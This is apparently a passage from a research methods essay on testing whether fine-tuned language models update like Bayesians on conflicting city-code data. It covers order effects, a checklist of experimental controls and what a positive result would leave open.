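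Chlon and colleagues found that reordering the contents of a prompt often increased prediction loss only slightly. Reordering the worked examples before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, increased Qwen2.5-7B's loss by 0.0023 nats. Reordering evidence passages for factual questions increased loss by 0.104 nats per token for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and by 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B. Chlon and colleagues conclude that a model can fail to be exactly Bayesian and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian would. The blocked orders in the city design are far more extreme than a random shuffle, so researchers should report their effect on loss separately from that of ordinary shuffled runs.

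Two corrections apply to training. First, runs in different orders may also differ in other ways, such as the random starting values of a LoRA adapter. Training several runs in one fixed order measures the effect of that variation alone, which the researchers can compare with the total effect. Second, if the differences between runs are small, an estimate from K runs is about (K − 1)/K of the true effect, so two runs would capture only about half of it.

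The method makes sense only when order carries no information, so it would not suit a version of the task in which later records reflected an office move. The averaged prediction is also not one that any single trained model makes. In the example above, the average is perfectly calibrated, but either trained model would give a badly skewed answer.

### A checklist of controls

- **Prior knowledge of the cities.** GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, but *Connecting the Dots* reports that it could tell London from Paris, so both cities should be famous. In half the runs, Tokyo should have the larger share, so that a general preference for Paris cancels out. Comparing runs in this way can reveal learning that the raw answers hide. In the coins task, all the models said that the biased coin's rate was 0.8 rather than 0.7, but those trained on 0.8 said so with more confidence. That difference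 alone correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.
- **Learnability of the minority.** One set of runs should keep the minority items and replace the majority items with filler, to rule out the capacity threshold described earlier.
- **Equal amounts of training.** Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, first compared training orders with 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems. When they cut both sets to 622, their ranking of the orders reversed. In the city design, blocks of 700 and 300 items differ in length by construction, so the 50:50 condition gives the cleanest test of order.
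- **Learning-rate schedule.** Every order should run with both a constant and a decaying rate. With the cosine schedule alone, the experiments by Chen would have suggested that order hardly matters unless one convention comes entirely last.
- **Optimiser state.** Because AdamW takes recent gradients into account, a model that has fitted its data well may take unusually large first steps on contrary items. Before the evidence-weight test, researchers should reset the optimiser in both models, then repeat the test without the reset to see whether it matters.
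- **Number of runs.** With k runs per condition and a standard deviation σ between runs, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8σ√(2/k). If σ is 1 in log-odds, 16 runs per condition can detect a difference of 1, and the 12 crossed conditions need 192 runs.
- **Repeat runs of striking results.** In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, the largest order effect among six pairs of skills was 6.2 percentage points, and two repeats of the whole procedure gave 1.0 and −1.5. More sampled answers per question would not have solved this. Sampling caused 86 per cent of the variance between seeds, but repeats of the whole procedure varied far more than the seeds did.
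- **Several measurements during training.** Chen and colleagues also saw an order effect change sign three times within one run, so a single test at the end can mislead.
- **Questions in untrained formats.** Training should contain only distances. The tests should ask for the city, the country and the food, and should include the reverse question of which code is in Japan. Multiple-choice questions should rotate the options, as *Connecting the Dots* did with all 120 arrangements of five choices. Open questions need a category for answers that name neither city.

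The researchers should also write down the prior, the assumed error rate and the prediction of each candidate before training. Chen registered three explanations for the order effects in advance, and the results ruled out all three.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the original experiment used, hides the optimiser and its settings. An open model exposes both, but one such model, Gemma 3 12B, learned hidden cities poorly with ordinary adapters. If no open model learns the consistent codes reliably, there will be nothing to measure in the rest of the experiment.

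### What a positive result would leave open

Suppose the answers follow the single-value posterior under one instruction and the mixture posterior under the other. Suppose also that the answers don't depend on order, copies of an item have no extra effect, and a belief based on more items is harder to change. These results would strongly support the Bayesian reading as a claim about outcomes, at least for this task, but they would not show that the network represents Paris and Tokyo as hypotheses with probabilities. The running average whose steps shrink as 1/(t + 2) passes several of the same tests, and it stores only an estimate and a step count. To test the claim about mechanism, researchers would have to find the supposed probabilities inside the network, change them, and see whether the answers to all the questions change together.

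Training order could leave a trace even if models trained in different orders gave the same answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found such traces in activations, and two of the city models might agree on every question yet respond differently to further training, as the models of Lu and colleagues did.

The design also makes the problem easier than most real ones. The code is new to the model, there are only two serious candidates, and the instruction explains where the conflict comes from. A model that updated coherently here might not do so for a fact that appeared thousands of times in its pre-training data, or for evidence about its own character, where nobody can confidently assign each example a likelihood.
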